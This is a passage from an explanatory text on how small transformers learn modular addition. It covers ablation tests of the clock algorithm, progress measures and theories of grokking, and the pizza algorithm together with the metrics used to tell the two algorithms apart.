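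The tests come in two kinds. If students keep only the proposed mechanism and the network still works, the mechanism is sufficient, or close to it. If they remove the mechanism and the network fails, the network needs it. Nanda and colleagues report both kinds:

| Change to the network | Loss | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Replace the 433 single-frequency neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | The formulas capture what these neurons contribute |
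| Keep only the cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) parts of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | The network does not need the other parts |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | The key frequencies are sufficient |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | The ten directions are sufficient |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 | The network cannot do without them |

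Keeping only the key frequencies discards all but 40 of the 12,769 waves in the logits and lowers the loss by 70 percent. Keeping only the ten directions halves the loss. These improvements rule out a hidden table, because if the discarded part had contained the real method, removing it would have ruined the answers. The discarded part instead behaves like noise that slightly blurs the network's output. Balcells repeated the test on ARENA's copy, keeping only the waves in a + b in the logits, and the loss fell by a factor of more than 100. The size of the gain therefore varies with the details of the procedure, but the loss fell each time.

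Removing the ten directions raises the loss to 5.27. Giving every answer equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.7, so what remains tends to favour wrong answers. The four networks with other seeds give similar results. Their losses rise to between 6.5 and 11 when their key frequencies are removed, and fall below their original values when only those frequencies are kept.

A good ablation also needs a control, because removing a large part of any network may do damage. *Understanding models trained on small tasks* recommends keeping a random set of frequencies the same size as the key set and comparing the results. Nanda and colleagues used a different control, removing each of the 56 frequencies from the logits in turn. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm.

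The word "necessary" should be interpreted carefully here. Balcells removed the contribution of one group of neurons at a time. The table lists the loss after each removal, along with the size of the group and the height of the wave that Nanda and colleagues measured along the corresponding directions. The two analyses appear to use the same trained network, since their key frequencies and number of single-frequency neurons match.

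| Key frequency | Neurons in the group | Height of the wave | Loss without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 44 | 0.0002 |
| 35 | 93 | 42 | 0.0005 |
| 41 | 145 | 45 | 0.0019 |
| 42 | 87 | 67 | 0.0052 |
| 52 | 64 | 64 | 0.0244 |

These losses are about 1,000 to 120,000 times the original loss of 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, but they are still small in absolute terms. Even a loss of 0.0244 corresponds to a typical probability of about 97.6 percent for the right answer. The network needs every key frequency to reach its original confidence, but four of them are usually enough to find the answer. The number of neurons is a poor guide to a frequency's importance. Frequency 41 has more than twice as many neurons as frequency 52, yet removing it raises the loss far less. Removing either of the two frequencies with the highest waves raises the loss most.

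A large loss after a removal test shows that the network relied on the removed part, but not that the part did the calculation. Students can see this in the same network. Before attention acts, the list at the "=" position is a constant that contains nothing about a or b. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the route that carries this list past the attention heads, the loss rose to 19.1, far worse than guessing, because the later layers had adapted to the constant. Tests that keep only the proposed mechanism are harder to pass by accident, since few ways of cutting out most of a network would make it work better.

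It also matters which part of the network students change. *Understanding models trained on small tasks* points out that changing only the logits is a comparatively weak test, because the rest of the network has already finished its computation. Changing the neurons tests an earlier stage of the computation. Nanda and colleagues also tested attention by replacing the curved function that turns scores into fractions with a straight line, since attention multiplies waves cleanly only if the fractions change in proportion to the waves. The loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷, so the curve is not essential to the network's method.

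Students are least likely to verify for themselves how ReLU contributes to the products. ARENA's notebook gives a self-described "handwavy" argument, which Balcells did not fully follow, so he took the step on trust. Ablating the logits doesn't test this step, because the results would be the same for any network whose logits had the form cos w(a + b − c), however its earlier layers produced them.

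## How do students watch the algorithm form, and why does it appear late?

The ablations in the exercise test a finished network. Students can repeat them on snapshots from earlier in training and plot the results against time. These results are progress measures, which change gradually before the visible jump in performance and are tied to its cause. In the network that Nanda and colleagues trained, they show the clock algorithm growing for about 8,000 epochs while the ordinary training and test losses stay almost flat.

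### Measuring a snapshot

To measure the restricted loss, students repeat the key-frequency test on a snapshot of the network. They run the snapshot on every question, set every wave in the logits to zero except the constant and the 20 product waves at the five key frequencies, and calculate the loss.

To calculate the excluded loss, students instead remove the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers draw on nearly all the waves, so they should survive the removal of 20, while answers from the clock algorithm should not. A low restricted loss therefore means that the algorithm is present in the network, and a high excluded loss means that the network depends on the algorithm to answer the training pairs.

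The other two measures use the weights instead of the logits. They are the Gini coefficients of the embedding and the neuron-to-logit map, which measure how unequal the Fourier components of each matrix are in size. To calculate each coefficient, students take the average difference between the sizes of two components picked at random and divide it by twice the average size. The result is 0 if all the components are equal, and 0.91 if five of the 56 frequencies have equal shares and the others have nothing. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 40 to 70 percent of the pairs, the final values were 0.75 to 0.80 for the embedding and 0.77 to 0.91 for the map.

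The last measure is the sum of the squared weights. It falls whenever weight decay shrinks the weights faster than the loss gradient enlarges them.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues divide the training of their main network into three phases. They call the second phase circuit formation. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation, here the clock algorithm.

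| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficients | Roughly flat | Rise slowly | Rise sharply |

During circuit formation, the training loss barely changes, but the excluded loss rises. The correct answers on the training pairs must therefore depend increasingly on the key frequencies. The network is gradually replacing memorization with the algorithm, without losing training accuracy.

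The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay probably drives both phases. The timing is consistent with this but does not prove that the falling weights cause the phases, and later researchers have disputed the point.

The four networks with other random seeds went through the same phases. All four finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between them.

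### Why the answers improve only in cleanup

In the middle of training, the logits are the sum of a contribution from the clock algorithm and a contribution from memorisation. Both raise the logit of the right answer on training pairs, but on test pairs only the clock algorithm does, while memorisation raises the logits of more or less arbitrary answers.

Suppose that on some test pair the clock algorithm gives the right answer a score 6 higher than its nearest rival, while memorisation adds 10 to the rival's score. The rival wins by 4. If the memorised part later shrinks from 10 to 5, the right answer wins by 1, although the clock algorithm's contribution has not changed. Test accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, so it can stay near zero while the algorithm grows, then rise quickly once the memorised part is small enough. The restricted loss starts to fall earlier, and accuracy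 with only the key frequencies climbs ahead of ordinary test accuracy, because both measures leave out most of the memorised part.

Once the clock algorithm fits the training data without memorisation, weight decay shrinks the weights that store memorised answers. These weights halve about every 700 epochs, so the 4,600 epochs of cleanup are long enough to reduce them to about one percent of their initial size.

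### What the measures leave out

Students can calculate the restricted and excluded losses only after training ends, because until then they don't know which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies from the finished network's neuron-to-logit map, then calculated the losses for earlier snapshots. A student with a half-trained network can instead calculate the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value, which Nanda and colleagues say gives broadly similar curves. But the student still has to know that the network will use waves, which Nanda and colleagues discovered by studying finished networks.

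Gini coefficients can be calculated without knowing the key frequencies, but they can mislead. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and the Gini coefficients for their embeddings ended at only 0.19 to 0.26. At a dropout rate of 50 percent, sums of waves in a + b − c still explained 86 to 89 percent of the variance in the networks' logits. A network's embedding can therefore look disordered even when the network adds in much the same way as those trained without dropout.

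The measures also did not predict when the jump would come. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general notion of a critical point that would let them forecast it. A falling restricted loss shows that the algorithm is growing, but not how large it must become to outweigh what the network has memorised.

### Weight decay and the cheaper circuit

The phases describe the delay but don't explain why a network that already answers every training question correctly would change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the new method is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits from smaller weights. After the network has fitted its training data, it can still lower the loss by raising its logits, but this takes larger weights, and weight decay pushes the weights down. If the clock circuit is more efficient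 than memorisation, training can reduce the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the clock circuit and weakening memorisation.

This explains a delay only if the efficient circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked the argument in a simulation with two lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training data. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell late. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were learned at the same speed, the test loss fell immediately.

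Their argument also predicts a critical dataset size, below which memorising should need smaller weights than the clock circuit to produce the same logits. This is because memorising each additional training pair requires larger weights, whereas the clock circuit handles new pairs without them. To study memorisation by itself, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which follow no rule. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that used the clock algorithm's waves did not.

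Varma and colleagues then took networks that had learned to add from the complete table and continued training them on small subsets of it. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, and that size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. They had predicted this reversal, which they call ungrokking. It is strong evidence for their account, because the networks saw no new examples and already had a perfect solution, yet they returned to memorising when that required smaller weights than the general solution.

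Near the critical size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. Out of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with partial test accuracy, and one reached 83 percent. Partial accuracy is rare because accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the circuits. These training sets contain 12 to 16 percent of all pairs, which may explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks had not generalised after 40,000 epochs with 10 or 20 percent. Memorisation was probably the more efficient solution at 10 percent. At 20 percent, the network may just have needed more training, since some of Varma and colleagues' runs took millions of epochs.

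Varma and colleagues do not explain why the clock circuit develops slowly. They concede that their explanation of grokking is incomplete, because grokking can also occur without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect.

### From lazy training to feature learning

The slow start is the focus of Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. A large network can fit its training examples by moving each weight only slightly. Its output then changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights:

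output after training ≈ output at the start + slope × (change in weights).

The slope hardly changes, so the network behaves like a linear model built on its initial random features. Researchers call this lazy training. Random features can be enough to fit a few thousand sums but not to work out new ones. According to Kumar and colleagues, grokking occurs when a network first fits its data lazily and only later changes its internal features. They call this later stage rich training.

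They tested this on modular arithmetic with a two-layer network, a squared-error loss and no weight decay. The network still grokked while its weights grew, which contradicts any theory in which the weights have to shrink. They then multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the network stays lazy for longer. Raising the constant lengthened the delay before the network generalized, and lowering it removed the delay. Changing the constant also gradually eliminated grokking in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer.

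*Position* (2025), which urges researchers to study simpler linear models first, lists other changes with the same effect, such as shrinking the starting weights or enlarging the targets. It treats grokking as a case of poor initialisation, which would make the long wait in the student exercise partly an accident of how the network starts.

Weight decay can still play a role under the lazy-training account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a network that quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly through solutions that fit the data towards one with smaller weights. Weight decay can start or speed up this drift, and without it the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp. On this view, Kumar and colleagues explain why the network begins with a worse solution, while Varma and colleagues explain why it eventually moves to the clock algorithm. Kumar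 and colleagues' account is less secure for the standard exercise, which uses AdamW, because they note that training with adaptive optimisers is less well understood.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

Neither account explains why ordinary networks so often fail to grok without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to computer arithmetic. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, so adding a number smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 still gives 1.

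A logit about 16 below the right answer's adds too little to the softmax sum to change its rounded value. Once all the other logits are further below than this, the computed loss is exactly zero. The gradient for the right answer also becomes zero, and that training example stops contributing much to learning. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

Networks without weight decay reach this point because they can lower the loss without changing any prediction. Once every training answer is right, multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than one makes each prediction more confident. Prieto and colleagues found that after overfitting, the gradients point largely in the direction of this scaling. They argue that the scaling causes the delay and that the collapse it eventually produces makes the delay permanent.

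They tested each part of the argument. When they trained networks on modular addition without regularisation, generalisation stopped when the collapse began, which happened earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit numbers. They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function s that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x is at least 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x is negative.

With this change, networks trained on 40 percent of the pairs modulo 113 grokked without weight decay, while their weights grew substantially. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues kept the ordinary softmax but removed the part of each gradient that only scales the logits. These networks generalised quickly, with no long period of overfitting. The theory predicts both results.

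They also showed that the task alone does not cause the delay. When they encoded each number as a random string of 14 binary digits instead of as a separate symbol, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

### Does grokking require regularisation?

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking on this task requires regularisation. Without weight decay, their network's excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the clock circuit did not form. Dropout led to grokking in all three runs at both 20 and 50 percent, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. They also report that less weight decay makes grokking slower. The averages in their appendix show the opposite, with grokking taking about 3,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3, so the two figures have probably been swapped.

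Later experiments limit the conclusion to the standard setup. Kumar and colleagues used a different loss function, so their result may not apply to cross-entropy. Prieto and colleagues stayed closer to the standard setup, training transformers and simpler networks on modular addition with p = 113 and changing only how the loss turns logits into probabilities. Their networks grokked while their weights grew, so grokking does not require shrinking weights either. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that weight size and grokking often change together, but that researchers have not established that one causes the other.

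Students should still expect a network with the usual settings to keep memorising if they turn weight decay off, but this result does not show that the clock algorithm needs weight decay to form.

### How a frequency wins

Nanda and colleagues were also puzzled that gradient descent could find the circuit at all, since each part is useful only with the others. One of their guesses was that the random starting weights contain many faint, partial circuits, and that training strengthens the useful ones. In 2026, He and colleagues proved a version of this for a network without attention.

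Each neuron in their network starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. For a single frequency with w = 2πk/p, the neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is the shift of its input wave. Its output weight for answer c contains cos(wc + ψ), with a shift of its own. If the neuron squares its input, the result contains cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Multiplying this by the output weight gives, among other terms,

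½ cos(w(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ).

This wave peaks at the right answer only if ψ is twice φ. He et al. show that training moves the two shifts towards this relation, and that a frequency grows faster the closer its shifts are to it. A larger input wave also makes the output wave grow faster, and vice versa. The frequency that starts with the best combination of size and alignment therefore pulls ahead exponentially and comes to dominate the neuron.

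The starting weights therefore determine which frequency each neuron will use, which is consistent with the key frequencies changing with the random seed. The proof assumes small starting weights and mainly concerns neurons that square their input, trained on the complete addition table. It does not explain why a transformer with p = 113 ends up with only a few frequencies overall.

In a separate run with three quarters of the pairs and a weight decay of 2, He and colleagues did observe grokking. They tracked the mismatch between the shifts and how strongly each neuron concentrated on one frequency. Neither measure requires a list of key frequencies for the whole network. After memorisation, the test loss dropped sharply while the weights were still growing. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and test accuracy slowly approached 100 percent. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer,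 the weights had been shrinking for thousands of epochs before the test loss fell, so the timing of the three phases in the table does not hold for every network.

Test accuracy in this run can partly reflect memorisation. The network in He and colleagues' run adds the embeddings of its two inputs, so it cannot distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. If one of these is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the network gets the test question right by memorising the training answer. Students can measure generalisation by checking accuracy separately on test pairs whose mirror image is not in the training data.

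The layers may also develop their structure at different times. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, argue that the output weights form a circle first. In their account, the gradients passing back through those weights then move the embeddings only within the circle's plane, while weight decay shrinks the embeddings' components outside it. Their analysis starts from a single circle, so it is at best a simplified model of the standard transformer, which uses several.

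### Learning while the loss is flat

In Nanda and colleagues' network, the training loss was already close to zero when the circuit formed. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, asked whether a network can also keep improving while its training loss stays flat at a level well above zero. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on 80 percent of the pairs for p = 31. Their optimiser takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep changing while the loss stays flat. Before these runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000.

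Throughout this period, all 20 networks had 100 percent training accuracy, and the training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8 percent. Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 percent. The share of the variation in the hidden neurons that depends only on a + b rose from about 2 to 12 percent.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new output layer to the hidden neurons at each snapshot, using only the training pairs. In every run, this layer reached 90 percent accuracy on the held-out pairs by update 6,500, at least 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. So the hidden neurons contained the information needed for new sums well before the network used it properly. Students can make both measurements without waiting for the final key frequencies.

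The result is less clean in other networks. In one-block transformers with p = 89 and p = 113, held-out accuracy approached 100 percent while the training loss rose, but the refitted layer lagged behind the network. Two-block transformers began to get training questions wrong after generalising. The training method is also sensitive to changes in setup. For networks with several hidden layers, none of the runs met the full set of criteria when Kumar and Sankaranarayanan changed the prime to 23 or doubled the width without retuning. Their experiments show that a network can be learning while its training loss is flat, but they do not show that this is usually the case.

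### Removing the delay

If the delay occurs because the network has an easy way to memorise, removing that option should shorten it. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tested this on transformers with p = 113, trained on 30 percent of the pairs. One change forced the vector passed between the network's stages to have length 1 and kept every logit between −10 and 10, so the network could no longer lower its loss by making these quantities larger. The table gives the average number of epochs the networks took to generalise, over ten runs each.

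| Network | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with LayerNorm and weight decay | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Fixed length, with weight decay | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Fixed length, without weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |

In the fixed-length networks, training and test accuracy rose together. At the higher learning rate, weight decay slowed their learning. These networks are weaker evidence against the need for regularisation than Prieto and colleagues' experiments, because fixing the length is itself a strong constraint. Starting the embedding with five ready-made waves saved only a few hundred epochs, so learning the waves does not seem to explain why a standard network takes so long.

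Yildirim relates the results to a law that Truong and colleagues derived in 2026. Under weight decay, the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the weights' squared size after memorising to their squared size after generalising, and is inversely proportional to the speed at which the weights shrink. Raising the learning rate sixfold made weight decay six times faster, and the standard networks generalised about seven times sooner. This is close to the prediction, although a higher learning rate also speeds up the rest of training.

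In the other change, Yildirim left the lengths free but fixed every attention fraction at one third. The standard network with LayerNorm then reached 100 percent test accuracy in all ten runs without the long plateau. The network therefore does not need to vary its attention fractions for this task, and varying them may help it memorise particular pairs.

The fixed-length design does not speed up generalisation on every task. On a task that combines permutations of five objects, it generalised in none of ten runs, while the standard network generalised in eight. The design suits modular addition because points on a circle differ only in direction.

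Penalties on the weights also have to suit the solution. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights prevented grokking. This penalty favours solutions that use few neurons, and they suspect that this works against a solution with few waves. Dalal and colleagues sped up training by applying the same kind of penalty to the amount of each wave in the embedding and unembedding, but they had to know beforehand that the solution would consist of a few waves to design it.

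## What is the pizza algorithm, and how was it told apart from the clock?

The pizza algorithm adds modulo p using the same circles as the clock algorithm. It averages the two inputs' points on a circle and gets the answer from the direction of their midpoint, whereas the clock adds their angles. Zhong and colleagues discovered it while asking whether networks that learn modular addition always learn the clock.

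### Two nearly identical networks

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, with embeddings, attention heads and MLP layers the same size as in the standard network. Model B has ordinary, learned attention. In Model A, they replaced every attention fraction with 1, so each head adds what it takes from the two inputs in the same way for every question.

The setup differs from the standard one in other ways. The input is the two numbers without an "=" token, and the network gives its answer at the position of the second number. Training used 80 percent of the 3,481 pairs, a weight decay of 2 and 20,000 epochs. Zhong and colleagues chose the small modulus and large training share for speed, because they wanted to compare finished networks rather than study the delay.

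Model A's attention weights are fixed, so its attention cannot compute the products that the clock algorithm needs, and ReLU is its only nonlinear step. Model A still learned modular addition, and its embeddings form circles, as Model B's do.

### The midpoint of two points on a circle

For one frequency, the embeddings place a and b at the angles wa and wb. Call the angle halfway between them m = w(a + b)/2, and half the angle separating them d = w(a − b)/2. Then wa = m + d and wb = m − d. When the angle-sum identities are applied to both points and the results added, half of the terms cancel:

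cos(m + d) + cos(m − d) = 2 cos d cos m

sin(m + d) + sin(m − d) = 2 cos d sin m

Halving these sums gives the coordinates of the midpoint:

midpoint = cos d × (cos m, sin m).

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at angle m = w(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos d| = |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. If cos d is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre but still on the same line.

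The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the center of the dial. On a twelve-hour dial, 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both give 5, and their midpoints lie in the direction halfway between 2 and 3. The sums 10 + 7 and 9 + 8 also give 5, but their midpoints lie in the opposite direction, halfway between 8 and 9. Each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which gives the algorithm its name. In the clock algorithm, all pairs with the same answer end up at a single point on the rim.

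The slices are easiest to see in a network trained on addition modulo 17 (Muşat, *Clustering and Alignment*, 2024). Each embedding has only two numbers, so a flat plot shows it completely. In runs where the embeddings formed a circle, the sums of pairs fell along lines through the origin, and the regions that the later layers assigned to each answer fanned out from the origin like slices.

### From the midpoint to the answer

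The midpoint's angle is half the answer's angle, so the network has to double it. The midpoint can be on either side of the centre, which changes its angle by half a turn, but doubling makes that difference a full turn, so both sides give the same answer.

The exact formula for doubling an angle is cos 2m = cos² m − sin² m, which requires squares. The pizza algorithm uses absolute values instead:

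|cos m| − |sin m| ≈ cos 2m.

The two sides agree at every multiple of 45 degrees and never differ by more than about 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos d| cos w(a + b).

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine:

(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 ≈ |cos d| sin w(a + b).

The network then uses these two quantities to score each candidate c, as in the clock algorithm:

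pizza score for c ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The clock algorithm's score is cos w(a + b − c). The pizza algorithm's score multiplies this by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle. Most tests that distinguish the two algorithms are based on this factor.

The calculation needs four absolute values for each circle, or eight ReLU neurons, but trained networks use more. Zhong and colleagues examined every weight for one circle in a related network that had no attention and one extra layer. They found 44 neurons, each responding most strongly to midpoints in a different direction. For a midpoint at angle t on a circle of radius 1, the weighted sum of these neurons' outputs was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), a shifted and enlarged wave in the doubled angle. Using many directions smooths out the errors of the four-part formula, and later researchers describe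 this step as numerical integration.

### A pair that succeeds and a pair that fails

The earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7 also works with the pizza algorithm. With k = 1, the two points are (−0.2225, −0.9749) and (−0.9010, −0.4339), so the midpoint is (−0.5617, −0.7044). Its distance from the centre is 0.90 and its angle is 231.4 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 462.9 degrees, the same total that the clock algorithm reached, so it also points to the right answer, 2. The absolute values give

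|x| − |y| = 0.5617 − 0.7044 = −0.143

(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = (1.2662 − 0.1427) / 1.4142 = 0.794.

The sum 3 + 6 also has the answer 2, but 3 and 6 are 154 degrees apart, almost opposite each other. Their midpoint is (−0.1387, −0.1740), in the same direction as before but only 0.22 from the centre. The first two rows of the table show the scores for both pairs.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
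|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4, k = 1 | −0.14 | 0.53 | **0.81** | 0.47 | −0.22 | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| 3 + 6, k = 1 | −0.04 | 0.13 | **0.20** | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 3 + 6, k = 2 | −0.68 | −0.13 | **0.73** | −0.20 | −0.64 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 3 + 6, both circles | −0.71 | 0.01 | **0.93** | −0.08 | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

With k = 1, the formula still ranks the right answer first for 3 + 6, but by only 0.07, compared with 0.27 for 5 + 4. A real network is never this exact, so suppose another part of it adds 0.1 to the score of candidate 1. The right answer still scores higher than candidate 1 for 5 + 4, at 0.81 to 0.63, but it scores lower for 3 + 6, at 0.20 to 0.23.

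With an even modulus, some pairs fail even without such a disturbance. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The later layers therefore can't distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10 using this circle alone. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but a small disturbance can still cause errors for pairs that are nearly opposite.

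### How extra circles repair the failure

A second frequency arranges the numbers differently. With k = 2, 3 and 6 are next to each other, and their midpoint is 0.90 from the centre. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer a lead of 0.63 (last row of the table). In the clock algorithm, the lead is the same for every pair with a given answer, and using several frequencies widens it. The pizza algorithm also needs several frequencies because each circle has different weak pairs.

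Zhong and colleagues found a more specific repair as well. Each of Model A's three main circles has a companion with twice its frequency, which they call an accompanying pizza. Doubling w in the midpoint formula shows how a companion helps:

midpoint on the companion = cos w(a − b) × (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)).

The angle w(a + b) is the angle of the answer, so the network needs no absolute values here. When a and b are opposite on the main circle, cos w(a − b) is −1, and the companion's midpoint points directly away from the answer. The output weights therefore reverse the sign of its contribution, and the companion score is −cos w(a − b) × cos w(a + b − c). This score supports the right answer most strongly where the main circle gives no information. It counts against the right answer when a and b are equal or close together, but the main circle is strongest there and can outweigh it.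 When Zhong and colleagues kept only a companion circle in Model A's embedding, this formula explained 97.2 to 97.7 percent of the variance in the logits.

The companions seem to matter mainly early in training. In a constant-attention network after 600 epochs, removing a companion circle lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. In the finished Model A, removing all the companions lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form to compensate for the main circles' weak pairs, and that weight decay later removes most of their effect on the answers but leaves them visible in the embedding. A circle in an embedding plot may therefore contribute little to the finished network's answers.

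### Testing the formulas on Model A

The most direct test compares the two formulas with the logits. To look at one circle at a time, Zhong and colleagues kept only two of the embedding's principal components (the directions in which a set of points varies most), chosen so that the numbers formed a circle, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. They call this circle isolation.

For each of Model A's three main circles, the pizza formula explained 99.2 to 99.3 percent of the variance across all 205,379 logits, and the clock formula explained 75.4 to 75.6 percent.

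The clock's 75 percent does not mean that Model A is partly a clock, because the clock formula can explain most of the variance in logits that come purely from the pizza formula. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from the pizza formula and found that waves in a + b − c explained 81 percent of their variance. The pizza formula's factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| averages 2/π, or about 0.64, over all pairs, and its square averages one half. Replacing the factor with its average therefore keeps (0.64)² / 0.5, or 81 percent, of the variance.

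Accuracy after circle isolation also suggests that Model A uses the pizza algorithm and Model B uses the clock. With one circle, Model A got 32.8 percent of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain values of a − b, as expected of the pizza algorithm when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. With the first six principal components, which make up three circles, it got 91.4 percent right. Model B got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

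Model B did not match its formula perfectly either. After circle isolation, the logit of its correct answer varied with a + b, although the clock formula predicts the same value for every pair. Zhong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the network adds the angles almost without error but scores the candidates less exactly when it has only one circle.

### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

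To classify hundreds of networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues turned two of the differences between the models into numbers.

Gradient symmetricity measures whether the network treats its two inputs alike. For a given question and candidate answer, the gradient with respect to an input's embedding is the direction in which a small change to that embedding would raise the candidate's logit fastest. If g_a and g_b are the gradients for the two inputs, then

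gradient symmetricity = average of (g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| |g_b|).

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. Zhong and colleagues averaged this cosine over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. The average was 99.37 percent for Model A and 33.36 percent for Model B.

The pizza algorithm should score 100 percent because it uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect. In the clock's product formula, the gradient for each input depends on the other input. For one circle, the gradients g_a and g_b point at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so the cosine between them is cos w(a − b), which averages zero over all pairs. Model B scores well below 100 percent but well above zero, so it is not a pure example of the product formula.

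Model A's high score follows almost directly from its design, since constant attention adds the inputs together before they reach the neurons. The score is good evidence that Model A doesn't use the clock, but weak evidence for anything as specific as finding slices. Zhong and colleagues use this measure only to rule out the clock, and rely on the second measure to identify the pizza.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. Students can calculate it in three steps:

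1. For every pair, record the logit of the right answer.
2. Group the pairs by their difference a − b modulo p, calculate the standard deviation of the recorded logits within each group, and average these standard deviations over the groups.
3. Divide the result by the standard deviation over all pairs.

In symbols, if L(a, b) is the right answer's logit and s is its standard deviation over all pairs,

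distance irrelevance = (1/p) × (sum over each difference D of the standard deviation of L among pairs with a − b = D) / s.

If the logit depends only on the difference, it doesn't vary within any group and the result is 0. The result is close to 1 when the difference has no influence, because each group then varies about as much as the whole set. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues describe 0 to 0.4 as typical of the pizza and 0.4 to 1 as typical of the clock, but use 0.6 as the cutoff when classifying networks.

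The measure has a limitation at the clock end of the scale. An ideal clock network would give the right answer the same logit for every pair, so both standard deviations would be zero and the ratio undefined. A high score therefore shows only that the irregularities in a real network's logits are unrelated to a − b, not that attention multiplied anything. The networks that Sager and colleagues trained scored above 0.97, even though they have no attention and receive the two inputs side by side instead of added together.

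### Turning attention up gradually

Model A and Model B are the two ends of a scale. Zhong and colleagues filled in the middle with a setting α, the attention rate, which mixes a head's learned attention fractions M with a table J containing only 1s:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

The network is Model A when the attention rate α is 0 and Model B when it is 1. The researchers trained many one-layer networks at random attention rates, first with the width fixed at 128 and then with widths from 32 to 512. The width is the number of entries in each embedding, and the number of neurons grows with it.

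At low attention rates, most networks with circular embeddings had the low distance irrelevance and high gradient symmetricity of the pizza. Above a certain rate, most had the opposite pattern, which is characteristic of the clock. This threshold rose almost linearly with width, so wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become clocks. Zhong and colleagues explain this by the relative strength of the layers. A wider network has more neurons to compute the pizza's absolute values, but each attention fraction is still a single number.

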